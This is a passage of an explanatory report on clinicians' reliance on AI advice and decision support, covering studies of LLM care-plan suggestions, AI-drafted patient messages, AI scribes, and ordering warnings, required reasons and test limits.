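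The doctors in the Google study exercised some judgment. One rejected a suggestion to start thyroid hormone treatment before a test had confirmed the diagnosis, but accepted other parts of the AI's advice. Still, the doctors left only 7.5% of their plans unchanged in specialist cases, compared with 22.1% in ordinary clinic cases. Adherence in the specialist cases doubled, from 30.2% to 60.4%, so the doctors had good reason to rely on the AI in those cases, though they were also less able to tell when it was wrong.

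### Checking suggestions against real patients

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring whether suggested tests were useful, because the researchers could compare them with laboratory results. They worked with 21 community health workers, who have three years of training, at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. For each of 660 patients, the health worker wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A doctor at the clinic examined the same patient separately and provided the actual care.

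The health workers' plans never determined what happened to a patient, so the study measured what they would have ordered. This protected patients but removed some of the usual reasons to limit orders or to order too much, such as cost, pressure from patients and the clinic's income.

The AI suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient, and the health workers followed 34% of them. They changed their test orders for 33% of patients and their prescriptions for 54%. After 95% of visits, they reported that the advice had helped them provide better care.

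The effect on testing depended on the disease. The researchers tested consenting patients with relevant symptoms for malaria, urinary infection and anemia, whether or not anyone had ordered the test. The table gives the share of patients for whom each plan included the test.

| Test | Health worker alone | With AI advice | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 54.4% | 50.4% | 24.0% |
| Urinary infection | 7.6% | 11.6% | 4.0% |
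| Anemia | 9.1% | 14.5% | 4.5% |

The reduction in malaria testing was mostly sensible. The study took place in the dry season, when few people have malaria, and the health workers were testing more than twice as many patients as the doctors. AI advice led them to drop 30 tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In the positive case, the health worker misunderstood the AI's advice to make sure the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, and removed the test but kept the drug.

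Of 27 extra anemia tests, one was positive, a rate of 3.7%. The researchers' own screening found anemia in about 11% of patients, so picking patients with relevant symptoms at random would have had a higher success rate than the AI's suggestions, although this comparison rests on a single positive result. Of 15 extra urine tests, one was positive, slightly above the rate in the screening. These tests cost only about 50 cents each, and Abaluck and colleagues don't rule out that finding one more infection was worth the cost.

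The net increase across the three conditions was only 11 tests, much smaller than Aran's results would suggest. This may be partly because the health workers already ordered more tests than doctors, which left some for the AI to remove, and partly because the researchers wrote the AI's instructions to discourage excessive testing. Even so, tests that doctors judged unlikely to be useful rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

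#### Accepting good and bad suggestions alike

Abaluck and colleagues also checked whether health workers were more likely to follow the better suggestions. They used GPT-5 to label whether each suggestion would move the plan closer to the doctor's or further from it, and whether the health worker had followed it. The uptake of each kind is the number followed divided by the number made.

| Type of suggestion | Uptake when it moved the plan closer to the doctor's | Uptake when it moved the plan further away |
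|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to patients | 34% | 11% |

The health workers were fairly good at rejecting poor advice for patients and somewhat able to reject poor prescriptions, but they hardly distinguished good test suggestions from poor ones. They turned down more than half of the suggested tests, yet the rejected tests were nearly as good as the accepted ones.

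Unnecessary tests can add up to a large cost, even when each one is cheap. A wrong drug can hurt the patient, but a single unnecessary urine test may seem too harmless to think much about, because it costs little and the result will settle the question anyway. In the earlier rule for when checking is worthwhile, this corresponds to a low *L*, the loss from acting on an error.

The doctor's plan is an imperfect standard. Doctors also missed most of the patients with anemia, so departing from a doctor's plan wasn't always a mistake. The low rate of reported errors is an imperfect measure too. Health workers reported an AI error after only 0.5% of visits, but at the end of the study 56% of them said the AI sometimes made errors. Reporting an error required a written explanation, so it was easier not to report one.

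Plans can also look better to doctors who read only the written records than to doctors who have examined the patient. Senior academic doctors used the records of 59 selected patients to compare the health workers' plans before and after the AI advice. The share of plans in which they found errors was about 16 percentage points lower after the advice. Doctors who had examined the same patients saw a drop of less than 4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

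Much of this disagreement seems to involve patients with untreated high blood pressure. The AI prompted health workers to address it, and the academic doctors gave them more credit for this than the on-site doctors did. The academics may have had a better grasp of the long-term risks, or the on-site doctors may have known that the patients had come about something else and were unlikely to keep taking the tablets. Either way, the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about the Google study, where the grader had only a written case and plan.

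### When the advice is wrong

Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 medRxiv preprint in which 225 doctors received written cases about critically ill neurological patients, along with AI advice. Doctors made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time when the researchers had steered the advice toward a harmful choice, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two doctors detected the manipulation.

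The 47-point difference is very large, but over-reliance on bad advice doesn't explain all of it. Sound advice presumably steered some doctors away from harmful choices, so the rate of harmful choices without any AI could be well above 2.0%. The detection figure also understates how well the doctors avoided harm, because a doctor can reject a bad suggestion without suspecting manipulation. The doctors avoided the harmful choice in about half of the decisions. Still, a failure rate anywhere near half would be unacceptable to a hospital that relies on doctors to catch harmful suggestions.

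Training doesn't seem to prevent over-reliance on AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers randomly assigned some doctors to a version with serious errors inserted, and those doctors did significantly worse. Because all the doctors had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

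Other experiments have found doctors harder to mislead. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that doctors' diagnostic accuracy held steady when an AI gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation, while laypeople's fell by about 21%. Doctors may also ignore advice that would have helped them. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for fictitious patients. Machine recommendations didn't make their choices significantly more accurate.

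Differences in what doctors already know could explain some of this variation. A doctor facing an unfamiliar specialist decision has much less to compare the AI's answer with than one who recognizes the illness. The studies also differ in the kind of decision and in how plausible the errors were, so there is no single rate at which doctors accept bad advice. The 49.4% is best read as an example of how bad results can get when someone designs the advice to mislead.

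#### Learning from outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) used an invented disease and an invented drug to test whether doctors would notice a faulty AI once they saw what happened to their patients. In the first of two experiments, 105 doctors saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly labeled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. The doctors decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

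The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. But the doctors followed the labels in their treatment decisions and struggled to learn from the results that the labels were wrong. In the second experiment, the drug didn't work for anyone, and the doctors also failed to realize this.

Following the labels can create evidence that seems to support them. Suppose a doctor gives the drug to 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and to 15 of the 30 others. On average, about 18 patients in the first group will recover (about 17 treated and 1 untreated), compared with between 13 and 14 in the second. She sees more recoveries in the group where the AI predicted them. To discover the mistake, she would have to compare only the treated patients, who recovered at the same 70% rate in both groups.

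The doctors reasonably trusted the labels at first, since they knew nothing else about the patients, but they were wrong to keep trusting them as the results came in. This mistake may have little to do with AI. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, with labels not described as coming from AI. In the first experiment with doctors, those with a more positive attitude toward AI weren't clearly more likely to base their treatment decisions on the labels.

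Real patients would give doctors more information, but usually much slower and less reliable feedback. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may get no feedback at all. The result comes back normal, the patient is relieved, and she doesn't find out that she shouldn't have ordered it.

### AI scribes that prepare orders

AI scribes, such as the Epic and Microsoft products described earlier, prepare orders from what the doctor and patient say. Unlike with the systems in these experiments, the doctor has usually already made the decision. Very little evidence exists so far on whether AI scribes change the number of orders. The large study of AI scribes that JAMA published in 2026 measured doctors' time and the number of visits, which don't show whether the number of orders changed.

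The closest evidence comes from Apathy and colleagues, who found that orders per visit rose 26.8% when human staff began to prepare orders for doctors. An AI scribe might have a similar effect if doctors order more when they don't have to type the orders themselves. But nurses and assistants may add orders on their own initiative or follow a clinic's standing instructions, while an AI scribe limited to the conversation has less opportunity to add orders.

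An AI scribe can increase orders for a good reason, by catching ones the doctor would have forgotten, or a bad one, by treating passing remarks as instructions. Suppose a scribe prepares 100 orders, 90 that the doctor asked for and 10 that she only mentioned as possibilities. Without the scribe, she would have remembered to place 85 of the 90. If she signs all 100, her orders rise by about 18%. Five of the 15 extra orders are ones she wanted, and the other ten result from over-reliance.

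A count of orders couldn't distinguish the five from the ten, but researchers could check the scribe's transcript to see which orders the doctor had asked for. They would still need to count orders per visit, because a doctor who saves time on notes may see more patients and place more orders in total without treating any of them differently.

The same transcripts would show which spoken orders the scribe had missed. When a doctor entered every order herself, she had to think back through the visit. If she now only reads the scribe's list, an order it missed may never reach the laboratory.

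## Messages drafted by AI

A doctor replying to a patient makes many small decisions, such as what to advise, what to ask and whether the patient should come in, whereas placing an order is a single yes-or-no decision.

American hospitals adopted AI-drafted replies because patients now write to their clinicians so often. Messages through online patient portals rose 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*.

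### How a draft reaches the inbox

Garcia and colleagues describe a drafting tool built into Epic's record system and used at Stanford in 2023. When a patient's message arrived, a language model sorted it into one of four categories: general questions, test results, medications or paperwork. A second model, GPT-4, received instructions specific to that category, along with the message, details such as the patient's age and allergies, and the note from the last visit. It then drafted a reply, which appeared in the inbox with the message. The system skipped messages that had attachments, weren't in English or came from someone writing on the patient's behalf.

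AI-drafted replies at UC San Diego took an average of 55 seconds to appear on a day when Epic measured them, according to *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024).

The clinician can click "Start with Draft", which opens the AI's draft for editing, or "Start Blank Reply". Neither button is a default, so she has to choose. But once she picks the draft, it works like a pre-filled field.

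The software at a Dutch hospital made clinicians open a draft from the inbox before they could send it, according to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025), but they could open it without reading it. In San Diego, replies that started from a draft included a line saying that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" the automatic text. The line was there by default, so it could appear on a reply the doctor hadn't changed.

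### Most drafts go unused

Over five weeks in 2023, the average Stanford clinician used 20% of the available drafts. Busier clinicians used a smaller share, so overall only about 14% of drafts were used. Use varied by job, from 11% among the four primary care nurses to 44% among the eight clinical pharmacists. English, Laughlin and colleagues (2024) report in *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* that clinicians and staff in Colorado used 12% of 21,323 drafts.

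*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) reported a similar result at a New York health system, where 75 healthcare professionals used 19.4% of drafts between October 2023 and August 2024.

In the Stanford study, "using" a draft meant clicking the button to start with it, even if the clinician then deleted everything. Counting clicks this way can overstate how much of the drafts clinicians keep. In the Dutch study, clinicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, a much higher rate than at Stanford. But when Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues compared the drafts with the replies, they found that, by their main measure, only 227 replies, or 25% of the total, kept a tenth or more of the draft's wording.

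Some of the low use probably reflects poor drafts. In New York, use rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved the instructions it gave the AI. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, physicians preferred short, neutral drafts, while support staff were more open to warm ones. Use may also have risen because people got used to the drafts. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*, cite a study by Afshar and colleagues in which better instructions reduced complaints about the drafts but didn't change how often clinicians used them.

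Newer models also write better drafts than the ones clinicians were ignoring in 2023. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Epic's drafts scored 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while drafts from the hospital's own systems, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 4.27 and 4.39. If better drafts lead clinicians to use more of them, how well clinicians check them will matter more.

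### Errors that clinicians leave in

The low rates of use might suggest that clinicians are hard to influence, but a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues suggests otherwise. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI replies to fictitious patients. Four of the replies contained serious errors:

- a misspelled drug name
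- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, treated as a stomach bug

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of 20 doctors missed each of the four errors in AI-drafted messages. Depending on the error, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the draft unedited. Only one doctor fixed all four errors.

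At least 65% of the doctors missed each error and at most 45% sent the draft unedited, so at least 20% must have edited the draft without correcting the error. Doctors who edit a draft therefore haven't necessarily checked it.

These findings don't really contradict the low use of drafts in hospitals, because the studies examined different decisions. The hospital studies measured whether clinicians started from the draft. Biro and colleagues asked doctors to review drafts, so the doctors didn't make that choice. A doctor could ignore 80% of drafts and still read the other 20% too quickly.

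Suppose clinicians have AI drafts available for 1,000 replies, and 5% of the drafts contain a serious error. If clinicians start from 200 drafts chosen at random and miss two-thirds of the errors, about 7 wrong replies reach patients. If they start from all 1,000 and miss the same share, about 33 do. Using fewer drafts reduces the number of errors that reach patients, but it doesn't make clinicians better at catching them.

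Clinicians probably use AI drafts most for simple messages, where the AI is more likely to be right, and start again when a draft is obviously wrong. This selectivity should bring the number of errors below 7, but the remaining errors will tend to be harder to spot. English and colleagues suggest that nurses in Colorado liked the drafts more than physicians did because physicians receive more complex messages.

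Some clinicians may use drafts more often for patients they don't know well. One physician in San Diego reported using them mostly when covering for colleagues, because those patients were less familiar and needed a less personal reply. But a doctor who doesn't know the patient is less likely to notice that a draft is wrong.

The experiment could exaggerate or understate the problem. No real patient could come to harm, so the doctors had less reason to check carefully. But 4 errors in 18 drafts is a high rate, which should have made the doctors more careful. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many good drafts made them less vigilant. If so, doctors may be even less vigilant at work, where serious errors are presumably rarer. The experiment also had no group of doctors answering without drafts, and some would probably have missed the blood clot without one.

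Clinicians seem to edit more in real use. In the study by Afshar and colleagues, they used 17.5% of the drafts and sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. If both figures are shares of all drafts, clinicians made few or no changes to about one in seven of the drafts they used, far fewer than in the experiment. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* similarly describes a "near-universal need for clinician edits" in hospital pilots. None of these figures measures how many errors reached patients, which would require comparing the replies with the patients' records.

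The way clinicians edit drafts may matter too. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing a draft directly or telling the AI what to change. Direct editing was more precise than telling the AI what to change, which took less effort but introduced errors. The drafts were mostly accurate, but the researchers saw signs of automation bias.

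### More reading and longer replies

AI drafts have mostly not saved time, though they were meant to. Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to receive drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 colleagues who never received any. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts led physicians to spend 21.8% more time reading before they began a reply (margin of error 5% to 41%). Replies became 17.9% longer, and the time spent writing them didn't clearly change. The extra reading time was modest, with the median rising from 26 to 31 seconds for physicians who received drafts immediately.

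In the Dutch study, clinicians who kept a tenth or more of the draft spent a median of 53 seconds reading and 74 seconds writing, compared with 34 and 88 seconds for those who started from a blank reply. The total time was almost the same, at 153 and 157 seconds. The replies based on drafts were much longer, at 54 words compared with 34, but the study didn't measure whether patients preferred them.

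Clinicians may still find the work easier, which would help explain why they like a tool that saves them no time. At Stanford, Garcia and colleagues found no change in time spent, but clinicians rated their workload lower (47, down from 61, on a 100-point scale) and reported less exhaustion. This is weak evidence because fewer than half of the clinicians completed both surveys and there was no comparison group.

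#### Drafts for messages that need no answer

The New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that clinicians never answered. Out of 1,000 messages, clinicians would answer about 200 and start from the draft in about 39 cases. NYU Tandon reports a median response time of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without. If the 24-second difference is working time saved, 39 drafts save about 16 minutes. Clinicians would lose all of that time if they spent one second looking at each of the other 961 drafts.

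A newer study at Columbia University's medical center is consistent with this. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* reports that patients got an answer 29.5% sooner when clinicians used the AI drafting tool, but overall response times rose 8.6% after the hospital introduced it. Clinicians probably chose drafts for messages that were quick to answer anyway, which would explain part of the 29.5% difference. The researchers attribute the overall slowdown partly to reviewing drafts.

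The Columbia tool didn't reduce work outside clinic hours either, and clinicians did more after-hours work on messages that arrived after hours. The drafts may have made it easier to answer one more message in the evening, although the researchers advise caution about this result.

Drafting only certain kinds of message would avoid some of the waste, but it's not obvious which kinds to choose. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a study by Poursoltan and colleagues in which physicians took longest to edit messages that interpreted clinical information, but spent more time in total on scheduling edits because they were so frequent.

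### Too much treatment and too few questions

A draft can also influence what a doctor recommends. In an example from Tai-Seale and colleagues, the draft reply to a patient with elbow pain mentioned a possible X-ray or physical therapy referral. The physician kept only the opening sentence about the patient's knee, and wrote that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without a recent injury and that an examination should come first. A physician who read the draft less carefully might have left the X-ray in.

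Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, studied how AI drafts differ from clinicians' replies. The Dartmouth team trained models on about 144,000 of its 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians, and tested the models on small sets drawn from the rest. No clinician used the drafts with real patients.

The table shows the share of replies that contained each element. The AI figures are averages for three small models, so they may not apply to the best current models. "Adapted" means after training with TADPOLE, a method the team developed.

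| Element of the reply | Clinicians | AI, unadapted | AI, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Question about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Treatment or testing plan | 19% | 82% | 31% |

The unadapted models hardly ever included questions in their drafts and proposed a plan four times as often as clinicians did. Seegmiller and colleagues warn that this could lead to over-diagnosis and over-treatment, though they didn't measure whether doctors would have left the plans in the drafts.

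The missing questions may be the more serious problem, because a doctor can delete an unnecessary blood test she sees in a draft but has to think of a missing question herself. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The AI's draft told her that the drug might require some changes to her diet, while the physician asked her whether she could be pregnant.

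#### How much editing a draft needs

To estimate how much a clinician would have to edit, Seegmiller and colleagues compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message. They calculated

*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep and *R* is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers. Suppose a draft makes ten points, the clinician's reply makes five, and they have two in common. Then *P* is 0.2, *R* is 0.4 and *F* is about 0.27.

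The best large model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26. Tim Burdick, a family physician on the team, guesses that drafts will help substantially only when clinicians edit less than 30% of the content. They would have had to remove about 80% of the content in Gemini's drafts to match the clinician's reply.

But when the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the score was only 0.24. By this measure, the best AI drafts were about as useful as a colleague's. So a low score may only mean that there are many good ways to answer a message. For example, some clinicians like to tell patients what to do if they get worse, while others think this burdens patients more than it helps.

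TADPOLE trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, built around themes such as empathy and questions about symptoms. Seegmiller and colleagues report that adapting models to these themes improved performance by 33%, but the absolute gain was small. The three small models' average score rose from 0.10 to 0.14 on one set of messages and from 0.16 to 0.20 on another.

The paper tested AI adapted to themes shared by many clinicians, although Dartmouth attributes the 33% to adapting it to individual physicians. The paper recommends individual adaptation as a next step because clinicians differ so much. That might save more editing, but doctors could find it harder to read a draft critically if it sounds exactly like their own writing.

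### Measuring a draft's influence on the final text

The Dartmouth score compares a draft with what a clinician wrote without seeing it. Comparing the draft with what a clinician sends after seeing it measures reliance, and the simplest way to do this is to count shared words. In the Dutch study, replies that kept at least a tenth of the draft had a median word overlap of 86% on a measure called ROUGE-1. Replies that started blank scored 16%, since any two messages about the same problem share some words. Only overlap above that level is a sign of influence.

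The measured overlap can depend heavily on the formula. For replies that started from a draft but seemed to discard it, the median overlap was 58% on ROUGE-1 but 1% on BLEU-1, a related measure that the researchers used to sort the replies. The estimate that only a quarter of replies kept much of the draft is therefore rough.

Word overlap is also a poor guide to whether anyone caught an error. If a 60-word draft contains one misspelled drug name, the reply will be 98% the same as the draft if the doctor corrects the name and 100% the same if the doctor misses it. A doctor who rewrites every sentence but keeps a wrong diagnosis in the draft will get a low overlap score, which wrongly suggests that the doctor didn't rely on the AI.

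Welzel and Vincent measured how similar people's answers were to AI-written text in several ways, including wording, structure, meaning and sentiment (how positive or negative the text is). Participants read a short story by O. Henry and completed an analytical and a creative task about it. For each task, the researchers compared every answer with the same AI text, including answers from people who had never seen that text. For example, if answers were 30% similar to the AI text without the suggestion and 50% with it, the suggestion would account for 20 percentage points.

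People who saw a complete AI answer moved closer to it in sentiment as well as wording, so a suggestion can change the tone of what people write. The complete answer was available only for the analytical task and the outline only for the creative one, so the experiment doesn't show that a complete draft has more influence than an outline. The researchers also built a writing screen that displays similarity scores as people write. It seemed to make users more aware of what they were borrowing, but only four people tried it.

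Doctors may be more willing to keep an AI draft's tone than its medical advice. In another of the San Diego examples, the physician kept the draft's pleasantries about a holiday weekend and a trip to Thailand, but rewrote the part about a prescription so that it raised concerns about the dose and side effects. That is a sensible way to use a draft, though a few published examples can't show how common it is.

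Drafts may also make different doctors' replies more alike. Hu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chen and colleagues in which six cancer doctors answered patients' messages more consistently when they had AI drafts. This is an improvement if the differences were arbitrary, but some differences come from one doctor noticing what another missed. About 7% of the drafts in that study could have led to severe harm or death if sent unedited, and doctors who all start from the same draft are more likely to make the same mistake.

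## Warnings, required reasons and hard stops

Hospitals can also try to reduce unnecessary orders by interrupting clinicians as they place them. Showing the price next to a test's name barely interrupts them. A warning makes them click, a required reason makes them write a sentence, and a hard stop may make them call the pharmacy. Stronger interruptions usually prevent more orders, but they can also delay orders that patients need.

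### Prices on the ordering screen

Sedrak, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of a Price Transparency Intervention in the Electronic Health Record*, tested whether clinicians order fewer laboratory tests when they can see what the tests cost. At three University of Pennsylvania hospitals, they randomly divided 60 tests into two groups and displayed Medicare fees for one group. According to Chung's summary, the data covered 142,921 admissions in the year before the change and the year after.

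The number of tests ordered per patient per day barely changed in either group. Laboratories performed slightly more of the tests with prices, an increase of 0.08 per patient per day relative to the others. Orders for the most expensive quarter of the tests fell a little, while orders for the cheapest quarter rose. Some clinicians may have overestimated the cost of the cheap tests, in which case seeing the price gave them one less reason not to order them.

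Many clinicians probably saw the prices too rarely to be influenced by them. When researchers asked trainee doctors at one of the hospitals about unnecessary testing, 91% blamed the habit of entering repeating daily orders on a patient's first day. A doctor who does this sees the price once, and the laboratory then runs the test every morning. Testing did fall for patients who spent time in intensive care, where treatment changes quickly and doctors may rely less on repeating orders.

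Other studies of prices have been more encouraging. Mrazek and colleagues describe a similar trial by Feldman and colleagues, in which orders for tests with a displayed price fell by 9.1% and orders for the others rose by 5.1%. *The effect of displaying laboratory test prices on physicians' ordering behaviour*, a review of European studies, also found moderate reductions, but it included few studies and little evidence on whether patients were worse off. A test's price is the same for every patient, so it can't help a doctor tell which ones need the test.

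### Warnings

Clinicians can dismiss a warning even when it is specific to the patient. *Promoting improved utilization of laboratory testing* (Krasowski, Chudzik and colleagues, 2015) reports that doctors at the University of Iowa's 711-bed medical center overrode warnings about duplicate tests more than 95% of the time. The warnings, which offered to cancel the duplicate test, appeared in a record system the center had installed in May 2009.

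In October 2009 the hospital replaced the warning with automatic cancellation. The software now also catches overlaps, such as a separate glucose test ordered at the same time as a panel that already includes glucose. Automating this is unusually safe because a second glucose result from the same moment would give the doctor almost no new information.

A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. If 90% of warnings are false alarms, a doctor who overrides 90% of them may be making no mistakes. Override rates also vary widely between warnings.

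| Warning | Share overridden |
|---|---|
| Duplicate tests, Iowa | Over 95% |
| Common tests repeated too soon, one university hospital | Over 85% |
| Painkiller that may not suit the patient's genes | 37% |
| Implausible or too frequent tests, two hospital wards | 23% |
| Repeat of an inherited-gene test, Iowa | 7% |

The second and fourth rows come from studies that Mrazek and colleagues review. In both, doctors got a warning when they repeated a test too soon, so the kind of warning doesn't explain the difference. The 23% figure comes from only two wards and 15 tests, while the hospital with the higher rate applied its rules to 53 tests and produced 106,780 warnings in a year.

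Doctors at Iowa ignored nearly all of the warnings about ordinary duplicates, but when warned about repeat gene tests, they canceled 99 and overrode only seven warnings. Doctors can easily see that a repeat is rarely useful, because a person's inherited genes don't change. In five of the seven overrides, the test had changed since the patient last had it. Doctors who wanted to go ahead with a repeat gene test were also asked to give a reason, which may have deterred some of them.

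*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that clinicians overrode the painkiller warning in 60% of cases where the patient had a record of taking such a drug before, but in only 4% of other cases. They evidently used what they knew about the patient, although a patient who has tolerated a drug once may not always tolerate it.

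Warnings can also catch slips. Before the hospital added a warning, about 9% of Iowa's orders for manganese, a metal that doctors seldom need to measure, were meant to be for magnesium. Krasowski and colleagues found only one such mistake afterward. A similar warning about vitamin D was needed because of the hospital's own errors. Staff had built 43 order sets containing the wrong test, and doctors couldn't deselect it in three of them. The hospital also corrected the order sets and trained its staff, so the drop in orders that followed can't be attributed to the warning alone.

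#### A large trial of warnings about scans

*Clinical decision support for high-cost imaging* (Doyle, Abraham and colleagues, 2019) reports a much more rigorous test with 3,511 doctors and other clinicians at Aurora Health Care in Wisconsin. Anyone ordering a scan already had to choose a reason from a list. The software used this reason and the patient's age and sex to score the scan's appropriateness from 1 to 9, following American College of Radiology guidelines.

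Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw a window when they ordered a scan that scored below 7 and a better option existed. The window showed the score and up to seven alternatives, colored green, yellow or red. The original order went ahead unless the clinician changed or canceled it.

Over a year, clinicians without the warnings ordered an average of 17 scans that would have triggered a warning. The warnings reduced this by 1.1 scans, or about 6%. The total number of expensive scans didn't change significantly. One reason is that a typical clinician's warnings suggested another expensive scan 69% of the time.

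Earlier studies that compared scanning before and after a hospital introduced such software had found that probably inappropriate scans fell by 50% to 80%. The difference is a good reason to distrust before-and-after results for warnings, including those from Iowa.

### Having to give a reason

A warning that asks for a reason makes it slightly harder to continue, and a doctor may realize while typing that she doesn't have a good reason. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) tested this kind of warning in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. Doctors who prescribed an antibiotic saw the relevant guidelines and a request to justify the prescription. The researchers call this design *accountable justification*.

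Inappropriate prescribing fell by 7 percentage points more with the request than without it (margin of error 2.9 to 9.1 points), according to *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*. All the doctors had already taken a course on the guidelines, so the estimate measures the effect of the request on top of training. An earlier pilot by the same group found no significant effect, but it was too small to rule out the odds of prescribing either more than halving or more than doubling.

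Required reasons may also reduce repeat testing. Mrazek and colleagues describe an intensive care study by Moyer and colleagues that used warnings to discourage repeats of three blood tests. To continue past the warning for one of these tests, ionized calcium, doctors had to give a reason. They continued after only 5% of these warnings, and ionized calcium testing fell by 48%. But the warning appeared only if the patient's last result was normal and from within the past 24 hours. Because the warning was well targeted, doctors might have dropped the test even if they hadn't had to give a reason.

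Doctors can also answer dishonestly. In the Wisconsin trial, a doctor could avoid a warning about a head scan by changing the reason from "headache" to "thunderclap headache" (a sudden, severe headache), which raised the score from 3 to 9. Doyle and colleagues found no difference in the reasons the two groups gave, and no sign that doctors were passing orders to colleagues who wouldn't see the warnings. They call their check for changed reasons limited, but with only about 17 warnings a year, most doctors had little to gain from cheating.

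A hospital can ask doctors for facts instead of a justification. In a study by Cadamuro and colleagues, which Mrazek and colleagues also review, doctors had to answer four questions before ordering an antibody test for a dangerous reaction to the blood thinner heparin. The software calculated a score from the answers, and the laboratory rejected the test if the chance of a positive result was below 2%, though doctors could overrule the rejection. Testing fell by about half, with no sign of harm to patients. Answering the questions led doctors through the reasoning that should come before the test, which a free-text box does not do.

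### Limits on repeat orders

These measures do little about repeating orders, because the doctor decides only once, however many times the laboratory runs the test. At Iowa, a single order could originally repeat almost any test, from several times a day to once a week. In July 2012 the hospital set a maximum frequency for each test. One order could then repeat a basic metabolic panel at most once a day, and the erythrocyte sedimentation rate, a slow-changing marker of inflammation, at most once every 72 hours. Albumin, a blood protein that also changes slowly, needed a new order every time.

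Orders for high-frequency tests, adjusted for patient days, were 8% lower in the two years after the change than in the two years before. Albumin orders fell most, by 36%, and sedimentation rate orders fell by 17%. Krasowski and colleagues estimate that the hospital saved slightly less than $400,000 a year.

Doctors could get round the limits by placing separate orders. A doctor who wanted albumin every morning for a week, for example, could order it seven times. The study doesn't report how many did this. The limit could still work despite this, because it made doctors reconsider a test each time they ordered it instead of only once at the start.

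The limits probably didn't cause all of the 8% fall. The hospital began displaying test prices in the same month, and there was no comparison group. Albumin orders also fell by more than the limits alone seem to explain. The hospital had earlier found that 29.9% of albumin orders came within a week of a previous one, so eliminating every repeat would have cut orders by about 30%, but they fell by 36%. Repeats may have become more common by 2012, or doctors may also have been ordering fewer first tests.

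A laboratory can close the loophole by refusing a test that comes too soon after the last one, whoever orders it. Mrazek and colleagues did this at one site of their hospital in Salzburg, setting a minimum interval of 60 days for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. Doctors with a special reason could phone the laboratory. The share of HbA1c tests run within 60 days of the last one fell from 15% to 1.1%, and the total number fell by 15.8%, which is close to what one would expect from removing the repeats alone.

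If the laboratory rejects a request, a nurse may already have drawn the blood. In another study in the review, doctors who requested a repeat test for inflammation within 48 hours saw a warning, but the ordering software couldn't block the request, so the laboratory rejected it later. Requests fell by 7.0% and completed tests by 12.3%. The difference suggests that for about one in 20 of the original number of tests, the hospital collected a sample but didn't use it for that test.

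### Hard stops

The best-known trial of a hard stop aimed to prevent bleeding in patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner. Warfarin is much more likely to cause bleeding in patients who also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* how they and their colleagues tested a near-complete block on prescribing the two drugs together at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals.

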